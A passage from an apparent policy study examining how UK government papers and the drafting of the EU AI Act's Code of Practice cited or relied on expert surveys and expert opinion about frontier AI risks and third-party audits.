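Officials handled expert opinion quite differently in their papers on the size of the risk. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in 2023. The paper uses surveys of AI researchers and criticises them. It also makes claims about what "many experts" think without citing a survey to support them.

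In the best-known passage, which is in the summary, the office wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, meaning a risk of human extinction or the collapse of society, but added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". In the main text, it wrote that many experts consider it a risk "with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". Neither sentence about experts has a footnote or a number.

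The office's reference list includes the 2022 AI Impacts survey, whose median answers were 5% and 10%. The office could have reported those figures and explained why they were unreliable, but it used a phrase that readers can't check.

The phrase "highly unlikely" is also ambiguous. Just before the references, the office included the "probability yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use to give such terms a consistent meaning. On that scale, "highly unlikely" means a chance of roughly 10% to 20%, and "remote chance" means up to about 5%. If the office used the phrase in that sense, it was attributing to the sceptics a higher estimate than the median researcher had given AI Impacts. It probably meant a smaller chance, since the main text says "very low likelihood". But the paper also uses other terms from the scale, such as "highly likely" and "almost certain", so the meaning is uncertain.

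Journalists reported the claim differently. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, kept the attribution to "many experts". City AM's *No10*, a news story published ahead of the summit, attributed the view that an existential threat was "highly unlikely" to "experts in the Government Office for Science". It presented an unquantified report of outside opinion as the judgement of the government's own scientists.

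### Who the office's experts were

The claim may come from the office's own conversations. Its staff carried out research and interviews between April and September 2023 and thanked more than 50 experts, 50 of whom are named in the acknowledgements. Eleven of those named, or about a fifth, worked at companies that GovAI would have counted as AGI labs, compared with about half of the respondents to GovAI's survey. Seven of the eleven were at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The other 39 named experts included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had spoken publicly about the danger of AI, as well as computer scientists, philosophers, a law professor, doctors and civil servants.

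This group is broader than GovAI's and probably more sceptical. Hassabis and Hinton had both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. If the office asked everybody the same question, it didn't publish the results. "Many experts" might mean ten of the people it consulted, or 30, or people whose work it had only read.

The office similarly wrote that "most experts we spoke to agree" that policy intervention would be needed to deal with the risks comprehensively. It used this to justify having no largely benign scenario for 2030. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* repeats the claim and adds that intervention would also be needed to make sure that people get the benefits of AI. The office consulted more than 70 experts for the two papers.

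"Most" is a stronger word than "many" because it implies a majority of a known group. The claim about "most" experts is also the one in these papers that would be most useful to someone arguing for legislation. But the office published no question, count, or description of the kind of intervention the experts had in mind. Someone who wanted a publicly funded testing body and someone who wanted a licensing system could both have agreed with the claim. The statements in GovAI's survey were also abstract, but readers can at least see them.

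### Dates for human-level AI

The office was much more careful about forecasts of when AI would match human abilities. It noted that researchers had surveyed experts, business leaders and the public since the early 1970s, but that the results were hard to compare because the questions and definitions differed. It added that such surveys could "suffer from small sample size, poor survey design, and the potential for selection bias". It supported this with a 2023 essay in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questioned the claim that half of AI researchers see a one in ten chance of AI wiping out humanity.

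The office then used the surveys cautiously. It wrote that those from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. The experts it talked to gave dates for the first artificial general intelligence ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some answered "never". Several people at the leading labs thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. In a note, the office said that the 2025 to 2070 range did "not reflect a large survey" and that it did not claim the sample was statistically representative. It gave no such warning where it wrote "many experts" or "most experts".

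The office also wrote that many of the people predicting that artificial general intelligence was imminent had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally couldn't examine the models. Companies need investors and users to believe that their technology is powerful. Discussions of expert surveys rarely mention this problem. GovAI's survey has a similar problem because about half its respondents worked at labs, but their interest is less clear. Lab employees who support mandatory-sounding safety practices may be making work harder for rivals or for themselves.

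### The discussion paper

The office's paper was an annex to *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a longer paper that UK government officials wrote to inform discussion at the summit. A panel of eight experts commented on the longer paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims that AI will soon be very powerful. Officials noted that the paper didn't represent the panel's views, and that it concentrated on "evidence for risks" even though some experts thought some of the risks were overstated.

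In the most thorough treatment of surveys in a UK paper, officials wrote that the median respondent in some surveys of machine learning researchers had put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at more than 10%, and added that the surveys had their critics. A note lists three surveys of researchers, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents and response rates of 20%, 20% and 17%. The third is the 2022 AI Impacts survey. For the first two, the note adds that the researchers who ran them checked whether non-respondents differed from respondents and found no significant bias, though there might be some in characteristics they hadn't measured.

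The two papers use different statistics, though both rely on AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. The discussion paper gives 2035 as the date by which the median researcher saw a 10% chance of human-level AI, while the annex gives dates for a 50% chance, around the middle of the century. Both figures are legitimate. An official planning for an unlikely but serious event has good reason to care about the 10% date, but needs to know that the same researchers thought a later date more likely.

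Officials balanced the 2035 figure by adding that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to generally match human performance within twenty years and did not agree that it was a concern. They cited two sources. One is an article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which shows only his own view. The other is the 2022 survey in which 36% of computational linguists thought an AI-caused catastrophe plausible. That result only loosely supports the claim that most researchers weren't worried, because a person can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war and still be concerned about AI.

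The paper also shows that officials had little trust in researchers' forecasts. They wrote that recent progress had "greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains" but had fallen short in others, and cited a comparison of the forecasts in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened since. The paper therefore used the same survey both as a source of forecasts and as evidence that experts forecast poorly.

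Officials described "many experts" on both sides of the question of whether humans could lose control of advanced AI. Many thought the likelihood very low, and some of these believed that attention to the risk distracted from present harms. Many others were concerned that a loss of control was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. Officials called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Even without a percentage, this is a fairer summary of expert opinion in 2023 than the annex's single sentence about sceptics, though it doesn't indicate the size of either group.

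The table lists the main claims about experts in the two papers.

| Claim | Paper | Support given |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2068 | Government Office for Science | Surveys from 2011 to 2022, with a warning about their quality |
| Artificial general intelligence between 2025 and 2070, or never | Government Office for Science | Its own conversations, with a note that they weren't a representative sample |
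| Existential threat "highly unlikely" | Government Office for Science | "Many experts", with no count or source |
| Policy intervention needed | Government Office for Science | "Most experts we spoke to", with no count |
| More than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035 | Discussion paper | Three surveys, with respondents, response rates and criticism |
| Loss of control very unlikely, or a real possibility | Discussion paper | "Many experts" on each side, with no counts |

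Officials documented expert opinion best on when human-level AI will arrive, where they needed it least because a date doesn't commit a government to anything. Legislation depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether to intervene, and for those questions they relied on unspecified numbers of unnamed experts.

On audits, for example, officials wrote in the discussion paper that external assurance of models, before and after deployment, "has been identified as an important mechanism for managing AI risks". They didn't say who had identified it, and the note attached to the sentence only defines "AI risks". They could have cited GovAI's 98% figure there as evidence that at least one group of specialists held this view. They then pointed out that government had little capacity for such assurance, citing a 2021 government report on the subject. The Government Office for Science also observed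 that companies often published reports on their own models without external review, and again cited no survey on whether they should get one.

### Tracing a footnote

In the Government Office for Science's paper, the note numbers in the text from about 80 onwards are one higher than the matching entries in the reference list. For example, note 85 is about the voluntary commitments that companies made to the US government, but entry 85 is a page about the EU AI Act. The correct source is entry 84.

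This affects the section on existential risk. The office wrote that the debate had led to calls for governments to treat the matter as a global priority, and attached four notes. Taken literally, one cites an article whose authors argue that people should focus on the harm AI already causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". After the correction, the four sources are the Center for AI Safety's statement, a television interview about a warning from an AI "godfather", Mitchell's criticism of the AI Impacts survey, and a collection of experts' reactions to the statement.

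The expert opinion behind the calls for action came from an open letter and an interview, and the survey appeared only through one of its critics. Counting this section as a British government citation of an expert survey would therefore be a mistake. The choice of sources was reasonable for a civil servant preparing a short paper, because the letter was a single sentence with famous signatories, while the survey's results would have needed a paragraph of explanation.

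None of the office's 189 references is to GovAI's survey, although the office talked to Anton Korinek, an economist who worked with GovAI, and cited research on governance. The office was writing about what AI might become and what risks might follow. AI Impacts' questions were closer to that subject, whereas GovAI had asked its respondents what companies should do.

### Parliament and the promised AI bill

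In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its members were blunter than the Government Office for Science. They considered fears about existential risk exaggerated and did not want them to distract ministers from more immediate problems. Like an expert panel report, the committee's conclusion came from a small group of named people who weighed oral and written evidence and explained their judgement, but the members were politicians who relied on witnesses for expertise.

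The same month, ministers published their response to the public consultation on the AI white paper. They accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, but only once governments understood the risks better. In principle, this made expert evidence more important, because the timing of legislation would depend on what was known about the risks. However, the response did not specify how much agreement among experts would be enough.

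The Labour government that took office in July 2024 went further. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, it promised to work towards legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had signed a statement from the campaign group ControlAI calling on ministers to keep that promise.

ControlAI's campaign statement opens by appealing to expert opinion. It refers to the Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 open letter, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. For a campaign, the letter has clear advantages over a specialist survey, because MPs recognise some of the names and opponents can't object to the response rate. But the letter contains no policies, so a legislator persuaded by it would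 still have to decide whether a bill should require independent audits, who would carry them out, and what should happen when a model fails one.

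## The 2024 survey of 76 experts on systemic-risk measures

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether particular measures would reduce systemic risk if the law required them. This question is closer to the one lawmakers face than GovAI's in 2023, when it asked experts what AI companies should do and left open whether a law should require it. The paper is dated 14 November 2024, when independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, and the researchers wrote it with the Code in mind. The AI Act required providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code had to spell out how.

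### Choosing the measures and the experts

Uuk and colleagues compiled more than 70 safety measures from earlier publications and cut the list to 27. They then tested the survey on 15 workshop attendees. A trial like this can catch confusing wording, which had been a problem for GovAI.

The researchers approached 303 people, and 76 completed the survey, a response rate of 25%. Another 29 started it but didn't finish. GovAI's survey had a response rate more than twice as high, but it approached fewer than a third as many people. Some of those who didn't answer were presumably busy, and others may have disliked the premise that AI needs this kind of regulation, but the response rate doesn't show how many had either reason.

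Of the 76 respondents, 31 (40.8%) worked in academia, 30 (39.5%) at non-profits and six (7.9%) in industry. In GovAI's survey, by contrast, about half the respondents had worked at AI labs. Six people are too few to represent the industry's views. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, wrote in a report on third-party assessments that they "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes, because a company's own teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring independent methods. Someone with that view could still agree that audits reduce risk, and the lab staff in GovAI's survey supported audits as strongly as the other respondents did. The shortage of industry respondents probably matters more for measures that would restrict what companies may build than for audits.

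The sample also covered a broader range of fields than GovAI's, including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. GovAI's researchers had recommended looking beyond AI safety and governance. Agreement across several disciplines is harder to dismiss as the opinion of one small community, but experts may know little outside their own field. A specialist in discrimination, for example, may know little about nuclear weapons or how to test a language model.

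Uuk and colleagues took four areas of risk from the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN threats, and harmful bias and discrimination. The final Code has a different set. Companies following it must by default consider CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an article in the online AI policy publication AI Frontiers.

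Only CBRN risk is on both the survey's list and the Code's. Manipulation overlaps with harm to democracy, and a cyberattack could disrupt a critical sector, but the survey had no separate area for losing control of a model. The researchers couldn't have known in 2024 which risks the Code would emphasise. Still, anyone who uses the survey to justify the Code's rules on loss of control has to assume that experts would have given similar answers about that risk.

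### Eight priority measures

Uuk and colleagues singled out eight of the 27 measures as priorities. The table sets them beside the nearest statements in GovAI's survey.

| Priority measure | What it involves | Nearest GovAI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Companies tell authorities and each other about accidents, near misses and security threats | Report safety incidents; share security information |
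| Third-party audits before deployment | Independent assessors examine a model before its release | Commission third-party model audits |
| Risk assessments before deployment | Companies analyse possible harms and dangerous capabilities | Assess risks; test for dangerous capabilities |
| Whistleblower protections | Staff can report safety concerns without retaliation | None, though one respondent suggested it |
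| Risk-focused governance structures | Companies set up bodies such as board risk committees and internal audit teams | Have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | Companies stop when a model crosses a line drawn in advance | Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear |
| Input and output filtering | Software blocks dangerous requests and answers | Restrict how people can use powerful models |
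| External assessment of testing procedures | Outsiders check how a company tests its models | Increase external scrutiny as models become more capable |

Depending on the area of risk, 70% to 91% of experts agreed that incident reporting would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be. In all four areas, more than 60% agreed that risk assessments before deployment would be effective.

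The figures for audits vary by 25 percentage points across kinds of risk. An expert might trust an auditor to find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but doubt that the auditor could predict the model's effect on an election. The 98% figure couldn't show such differences because GovAI's statement on audits didn't mention any particular risk.

Experts in one survey said that labs should commission audits, while those in the other judged whether audits would work. Someone can favour a precaution without being sure that it will do much good, so the two surveys together are not evidence that support for audits fell between 2023 and 2024.

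Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts which combination of measures they would prefer. Each of the three leading measures appeared in more than 40% of the preferred combinations. The agreement ratings were higher, but the combinations are probably a better guide to priorities, since a respondent can easily agree with nearly everything on a list but has to think harder about what to include in a combination.

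The researchers classed nearly all the experts as finding the measures technically feasible, but they included everyone who didn't tick "not feasible", even people who had no opinion. The result therefore shows only that hardly anyone thought the measures impossible. Respondents may not have considered how to carry them out. A technically feasible measure can also fail for other reasons, such as a shortage of auditors.

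### Assuming that everything works

Respondents rated every measure assuming that the law required it, companies carried it out well and competent authorities supervised them. Without these conditions, one expert might have rated audits as companies practised them in 2024 and another as a strict regulator might run them in 2030, which would have made their answers impossible to compare. GovAI's earlier survey set no such conditions, so its respondents may have had very different audits in mind.

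The assumption also raises agreement, because most objections to an audit rule are about how it would work in practice. The auditor may depend on the company for its fees, get only a few days with the model, or send its findings to an authority with too few staff to read them. Respondents had to put all of this aside and judge whether a good audit under a good regulator reduces risk, and it's hard to see why it wouldn't. It is perhaps more surprising that 38% still didn't agree in the area where audits had the least support.

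The assumption probably raised support for some measures more than others. Audits and incident reports depend on people outside the company doing their jobs well, while a filter that blocks dangerous requests depends much less on the quality of the regulator. The assumption may therefore have moved audits and incident reports up the ranking, as well as raising support overall. Uuk and colleagues could have tested this by giving half the respondents a version without the assumption, though with 76 people each half would have been small.

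The ratings also leave out cost, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation. An expert who agreed that audits would reduce risk took no position on how much companies should pay for them, how long they should delay a release, or whether a small developer could afford them. Two measures could receive the same rating even if one requires almost nothing from a company and the other takes months. People who draft rules choose between measures partly on those grounds, so they would need to get that information elsewhere.

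The assumption of a legal requirement also fits the Code only loosely. Following the Code is voluntary, although the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are binding.

Uuk and colleagues asked their respondents to assume that measures such as audits would be carried out successfully. Deciding how an outsider can examine a model without making it easier to steal is a large part of carrying out an audit well, and specialists were still working on this a year later. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) addressed it in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drawing on three workshops and individual conversations with 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. They ran the workshops between October and December 2025 for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Their project was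 not a survey and did not focus specifically on the EU.

### One idea on three lists

Of the first 73 entries on the long list that Uuk and colleagues compiled, 59 came from two documents. The first 50 are the statements from GovAI's survey, which Schuett and colleagues printed in order of average agreement. Uuk and colleagues kept that order, so third-party audits are third on both lists. Entries 65 to 73 are the nine processes from the UK government's paper on emerging safety practices.

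The organisations behind the three lists also overlap. GovAI and the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, both helped the British officials with their paper, and Noemi Dreksler of GovAI co-wrote both surveys. The later survey asked about audits largely because they were already on the earlier lists, so its result isn't a fully independent endorsement of audits.

A literature review is supposed to build on earlier work, and the survey would have been worse if it had ignored the best-known list of safety practices. The ratings are also new evidence, since the 76 experts were free to reject audits and some did. But the earlier work influenced which measures they rated. Because the experts could rate only the measures the researchers gave them, the survey is weak evidence that audits are better than alternatives it left out.

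The two surveys also shared some respondents. Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind let both groups of researchers publish their names. Others may have taken part in both, since many of GovAI's respondents remained anonymous. Even if all three named respondents supported audits both times, removing them would lower the later figures by less than two percentage points. Many of the other experts had probably seen GovAI's widely publicised 98% before they gave their own answers, and the effect of that is harder to measure.

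Whistleblower protection was among the eight priorities, even though GovAI had left it off its list of practices a year and a half earlier. One of GovAI's respondents had suggested it in the space for missing practices.

### Who ran the survey

Three of the six researchers, including Uuk, gave the Future of Life Institute as their affiliation. The others were from GovAI, Stanford University and the Belgian university KU Leuven, where Uuk is also a doctoral researcher. The institute, a campaign group, had been involved in the AI Act, whose application the survey was meant to inform. It states in Uuk's staff biography that he "contributed to shaping" the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. He also leads a newsletter on the Act with more than 50,000 subscribers.

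Uuk therefore had an interest in the result, because he had worked for rules on systemic risk and was now measuring support for ways of applying them. This is no reason to think the researchers miscounted anything, and they published the question wording, the long list and the names of respondents who agreed to be named, so critics can examine each step. Any bias is more likely to come from who was willing to answer. Three-quarters of the people approached did not complete the questionnaire, and people who think the institute exaggerates the dangers of AI had less reason to spend time on it.

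The same background made the survey more relevant, because researchers who had followed the Act closely knew which risks it mentions and that the drafters of the Code would need concrete measures. GovAI's survey, by comparison, was aimed at companies and several governments at once.

Rishi Bommasani, the co-author from Stanford, had a more direct connection to the Code. He was a vice-chair in the group drafting its transparency rules, so at least one person involved in the drafting was familiar with the survey. The paper includes a disclaimer that separates his work on the study from that role. The Code dealt with audits mainly in its safety and security rules, which a different group of experts wrote, and Bommasani's involvement does not amount to an official citation of the survey.

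The researchers wrote in their paper that experts "perceived" the measures as effective. The claim is stronger in *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Nexa's notice for a talk by Uuk at a research centre in Turin, where three measures "emerged as both highly effective" and technically feasible. The notice gives the 60% agreement threshold in brackets, so an attentive reader can tell that it summarises opinions. Without the brackets, the sentence would read as a finding about what works.

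### A study of European AI policy

Another group of specialists gave their views on EU rules in the spring of 2024. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues published the results in *Governing rapid technological change* in December 2025. They worked at Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, and the EU's research programme funded the project.

Ojanen and colleagues used the Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out the disagreements on a question that has no single correct answer. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually until they come closer to agreement.

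The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part in total, 14% of those invited. The 29 included seven EU policymakers, a group missing from GovAI's survey, and three people who worked in industry. The researchers didn't show the panel the full results of the first round, and they let new people join for the second. Participants therefore had little chance to change their minds in response to each other, which makes the study closer to two linked surveys than to a structured debate.

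The survey's main strength is that participants rated many statements for both likelihood and desirability. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely" or "very undesirable") to 5 ("very likely" or "very desirable").

| Statement | Likely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models | 2.7 | 3.3 |
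| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| The EU will set up new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| The European AI Office will become a powerful, well-resourced enforcement agency within five years | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The last row matters for the survey by Uuk and colleagues because their respondents had to assume competent supervision. The AI Office is the Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Delphi participants were close to neutral on whether the EU would have such supervision. They also ranked enforcement resources as the most important of six factors in keeping the Act effective as technology changes, with 84% rating them somewhat or very important. If the office turns out weak, measures that depend on it will do less than Uuk's respondents estimated, and the 62%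 to 87% agreement on audits would be too optimistic a forecast.

Participants were much more decided about self-regulation, with 80 per cent disagreeing that EU policy should continue to rely on it through technical standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One participant argued that the voluntary approach had failed in Britain because "model providers don't provide early access for testing, despite committing to do so". This single comment is the study's most specific argument for making independent testing a legal duty. None of the survey's statements covered third-party audits.

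The 80% figure is also weaker evidence about the Code of Practice than it seems. The question grouped three different arrangements together as industry self-regulation, and participants answered it before drafting of the Code had begun. Someone who objected to companies writing their own rules might have accepted a code written by independent experts under a binding law. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledged that the small number of industry participants may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They also noted that formal regulation was among the least supported options in a 2023 Delphi study by Bernd Stahl and others, which had a different panel.

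The researchers reported more agreement on priorities than their data support. They asked participants to rank five aims, including fairness and transparency, limits on market power, and safety evaluations combined with restrictions on development. Random answers would have given each aim an average rank of 3. The actual averages ranged from 2.8 to 3.1, with safety evaluations at exactly 3.

Participants were clearer about what the EU had neglected. Asked to choose up to three gaps from a list of ten, 55% picked the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies and the danger that industry would capture its regulators, while 23% picked too little emphasis on the safety of advanced models. None of Uuk's eight priority measures deals with market power. GovAI's statements and the UK paper's processes were all steps an individual company could take to make its models safer, and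 companies can't be expected to reduce their own market power. Specialists in competition law might have drawn up a different list of measures for the EU.

The community of specialists on EU AI policy is small enough for the two studies to share participants. Atte Ojanen, the lead author of the Delphi study, is a named respondent to the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The Delphi study appeared several months after the Code was finished, so the Code's drafters could have used the findings only if they had heard about them earlier, for example from one of the seven policymakers who took part.

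## The EU AI Act and the drafting of its Code of Practice

When GovAI published its survey in May 2023, the EU was already writing the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses of AI and put duties on companies whose systems help make decisions in areas such as hiring and policing. Its proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, and the success of ChatGPT made that gap hard to ignore.

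The European Parliament filled the gap with duties for developers of "foundation models", including a duty to assess each model by suitable methods, such as evaluations involving independent experts. Parliament's lead committees approved this text on 11 May 2023, three days after GovAI stopped collecting survey answers, and the full Parliament followed in June. Parliament's text therefore included outside testing before anyone had a real chance to cite the 98% figure in support of it.

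In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for developers of foundation models and wanted codes of conduct instead. In December, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a code of practice would explain how. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

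### Expert opinion in the negotiations

Experts made their case in public mainly through open letters and position papers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied with a letter. They distanced themselves from the more alarmist passages but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. In April more than 50 researchers and organisations, many better known for work on AI's present harms, signed a policy brief urging legislators to cover general-purpose AI. In June executives of more than 150 European companies warned that Parliament's version of the Act would make Europe less competitive.

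Legislators could learn from these texts that prominent people disagreed, but not which rules most specialists favoured. GovAI's survey was one possible source for that, but its researchers hadn't asked whether the law should bind companies at all, which the negotiators were mostly arguing about.

### What the recitals rest on

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

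Recital 110 describes these risks in more detail and attributes most of its examples to unnamed "international approaches". The examples include weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". That odd phrase also appears in the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, about six weeks before the negotiators reached their deal. The rest of the list also follows the G7 code closely, so the code is almost certainly the source.

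The G7 list resembles the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government in July 2023, which also covered weapons, cyber capabilities and self-replication. The recital's examples therefore came to the Act through diplomacy, and partly from those commitments. Neither the recital nor the G7 code names a survey. The recital also contains no estimate of how likely any of these events is, so the negotiators avoided the question that troubled British officials.

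Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find flaws; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the models secure. None of these duties mentions an outside evaluator. The nearest provision is recital 114, under which companies should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A company could read that as leaving the choice to itself, so the Code's drafters had to decide when outside testing was appropriate.

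### Thirteen drafters and a feedback form

The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation, and governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation. The office chose the experts partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. This criterion excluded the lab employees who had made up about half of GovAI's sample.

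Around 1,000 people initially signed up to take part. In its questions and answers on the Code, last updated in July 2026, the European Commission put the final number at more than 1,400, from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states. They sent over 1,600 written submissions and attended 40 workshops. The chairs missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

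| Version | Published | Written responses invited |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | Closed September 2024 | 427 submissions |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 submissions |
| Second draft | December 2024 | 336 submissions |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Deadline of 30 March 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None |

The "EU survey" mentioned in the second and third drafts was a feedback form, though readers could easily take it for a survey of experts. Participants used it to comment on the latest draft, and the chairs at one point asked them to report any duplicated requirements there. In the first draft, the chairs called the equivalent form "a form on the dedicated platform". In the second, they described the same round of comments as "a multi-stakeholder survey" with 354 submissions.

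This was therefore a consultation, in which a trade association and a single academic each counted as one submission. When the chairs wrote that "some respondents" wanted a change, they meant people who had filled in the form. They didn't publish what proportion of respondents supported or opposed any measure.

### Looking for the expert surveys

Neither GovAI's survey nor the one by Uuk and colleagues appears in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). At the end of the draft, the chairs wrote that they had relied on the working groups' review of best practices, nearly 430 consultation submissions, a workshop with AI companies, several international agreements, outputs from governments and standards bodies, and, "most importantly", the AI Act itself.

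The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the date on the paper by Uuk and colleagues, so the drafters could have cited that survey only if they had seen the results in advance. GovAI's survey had been public for eighteen months by then.

The surveys are also missing from the rules on systemic risk in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and from the chairs' explanations of their changes. The chairs explained that they had listed risks partly because major international frameworks recognised them. Their four examples were the interim International AI Safety Report and frameworks from the G7, the United Nations and the OECD. The report is an expert panel's review, so this is an official citation of expert opinion, though Bengio, who led the panel, also chaired one of the groups drafting the Code.

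The opening statement and commitments of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) name no expert survey either. The chairs wrote only that "the evolving literature on AI governance" continued to inform them. Both surveys belong to that literature, but the phrase does not show whether the drafters had read them.

Two of the drafters had co-written surveys themselves, Rishi Bommasani the later one and Markus Anderljung GovAI's, which produced the 98% result on audits. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on governance, whose part of the Code contained the rules on external assessment, so he was in the group that decided how far to require audits.

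This connection is closer than any in the British papers, but it is not evidence that the survey changed the Code. Anderljung had written about regulating frontier AI for years and would presumably have favoured outside evaluation without the survey. He also shared the work with Anka Reuel and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group, and all three had to consider hundreds of objections.

The only clear use of a survey to influence the Code is an advocacy citation in the survey paper itself. Uuk and colleagues wrote that their findings had "immediate policy relevance", gave the AI Act as their main example, and noted that the Code was due by May 2025. They concluded that the law should require reliable reporting, independent oversight and several layers of safeguards. Other organisations may have cited either survey in their submissions, but the drafts don't show whether they did, because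 the chairs summarised the comments without naming who sent them.

### A majority of AI safety researchers

The chairs cited no survey, but they wrote expert consensus into the rules of the second draft. Companies had to evaluate their models with "state-of-the-art" methods, meaning those that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. Companies could also test a model less if most AI safety researchers would expect its risk profile to be very similar to that of an existing model.

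A company's lawyers would have found this hard to apply. They would have needed to know who counts as an AI safety researcher, and somebody would have had to survey those people again every time the methods changed. The chairs suggested asking the AI Office about doubtful cases of similarity, which was more practical but would in effect have let the regulator decide what most researchers believed.

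The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), replaced the opinion test for similar models with conditions that a company can check. For instance, the new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. These conditions are easier to enforce, though a company still makes the first judgement about its own model.

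### External evaluation from draft to draft

Under the first draft, companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, by evaluators such as the AI Office and appropriate third parties. After deployment, they would give independent researchers enough access to study the models and promise not to retaliate against legitimate research. The chairs asked participants in the drafting who should count as an appropriate evaluator, when outside assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". Participants in GovAI's workshop had raised much the same problems in 2023.

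Some participants wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. AI companies in particular said that there were still few competent assessors and that the work could be onerous and unnecessary. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which no model could be sold without an outsider's approval.

In the second draft, the chairs narrowed the requirement to two situations. A company needed outside assessors for a particular risk if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself, for example when a test needed secret information about weapons. If a company looked for assessors in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

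The chairs also tried to calm fears that outside assessment would become a form of pre-approval. A company would send the assessors' findings to the AI Office only when it put the model on the market, and it could disagree with the findings as long as it recorded the disagreement. The chairs described this arrangement as consistent with their reading of recital 114. An outside assessor who found a serious problem therefore could not stop the release, and the AI Office would learn of the problem at about the time the model reached customers.

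In return, the second draft was much more specific about the assessors. They needed expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill, adequate information security and independence from the company, including a policy on conflicts of interest. Companies had to give them enough time, access and resources, and let them report their results independently. After releasing a model, companies were to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish outsiders who test the model within agreed rules. Suggested targets included giving assessors access within 30 days of a request and letting them publish after 60 days' notice. The chairs noted that few respondents had objected to this part.

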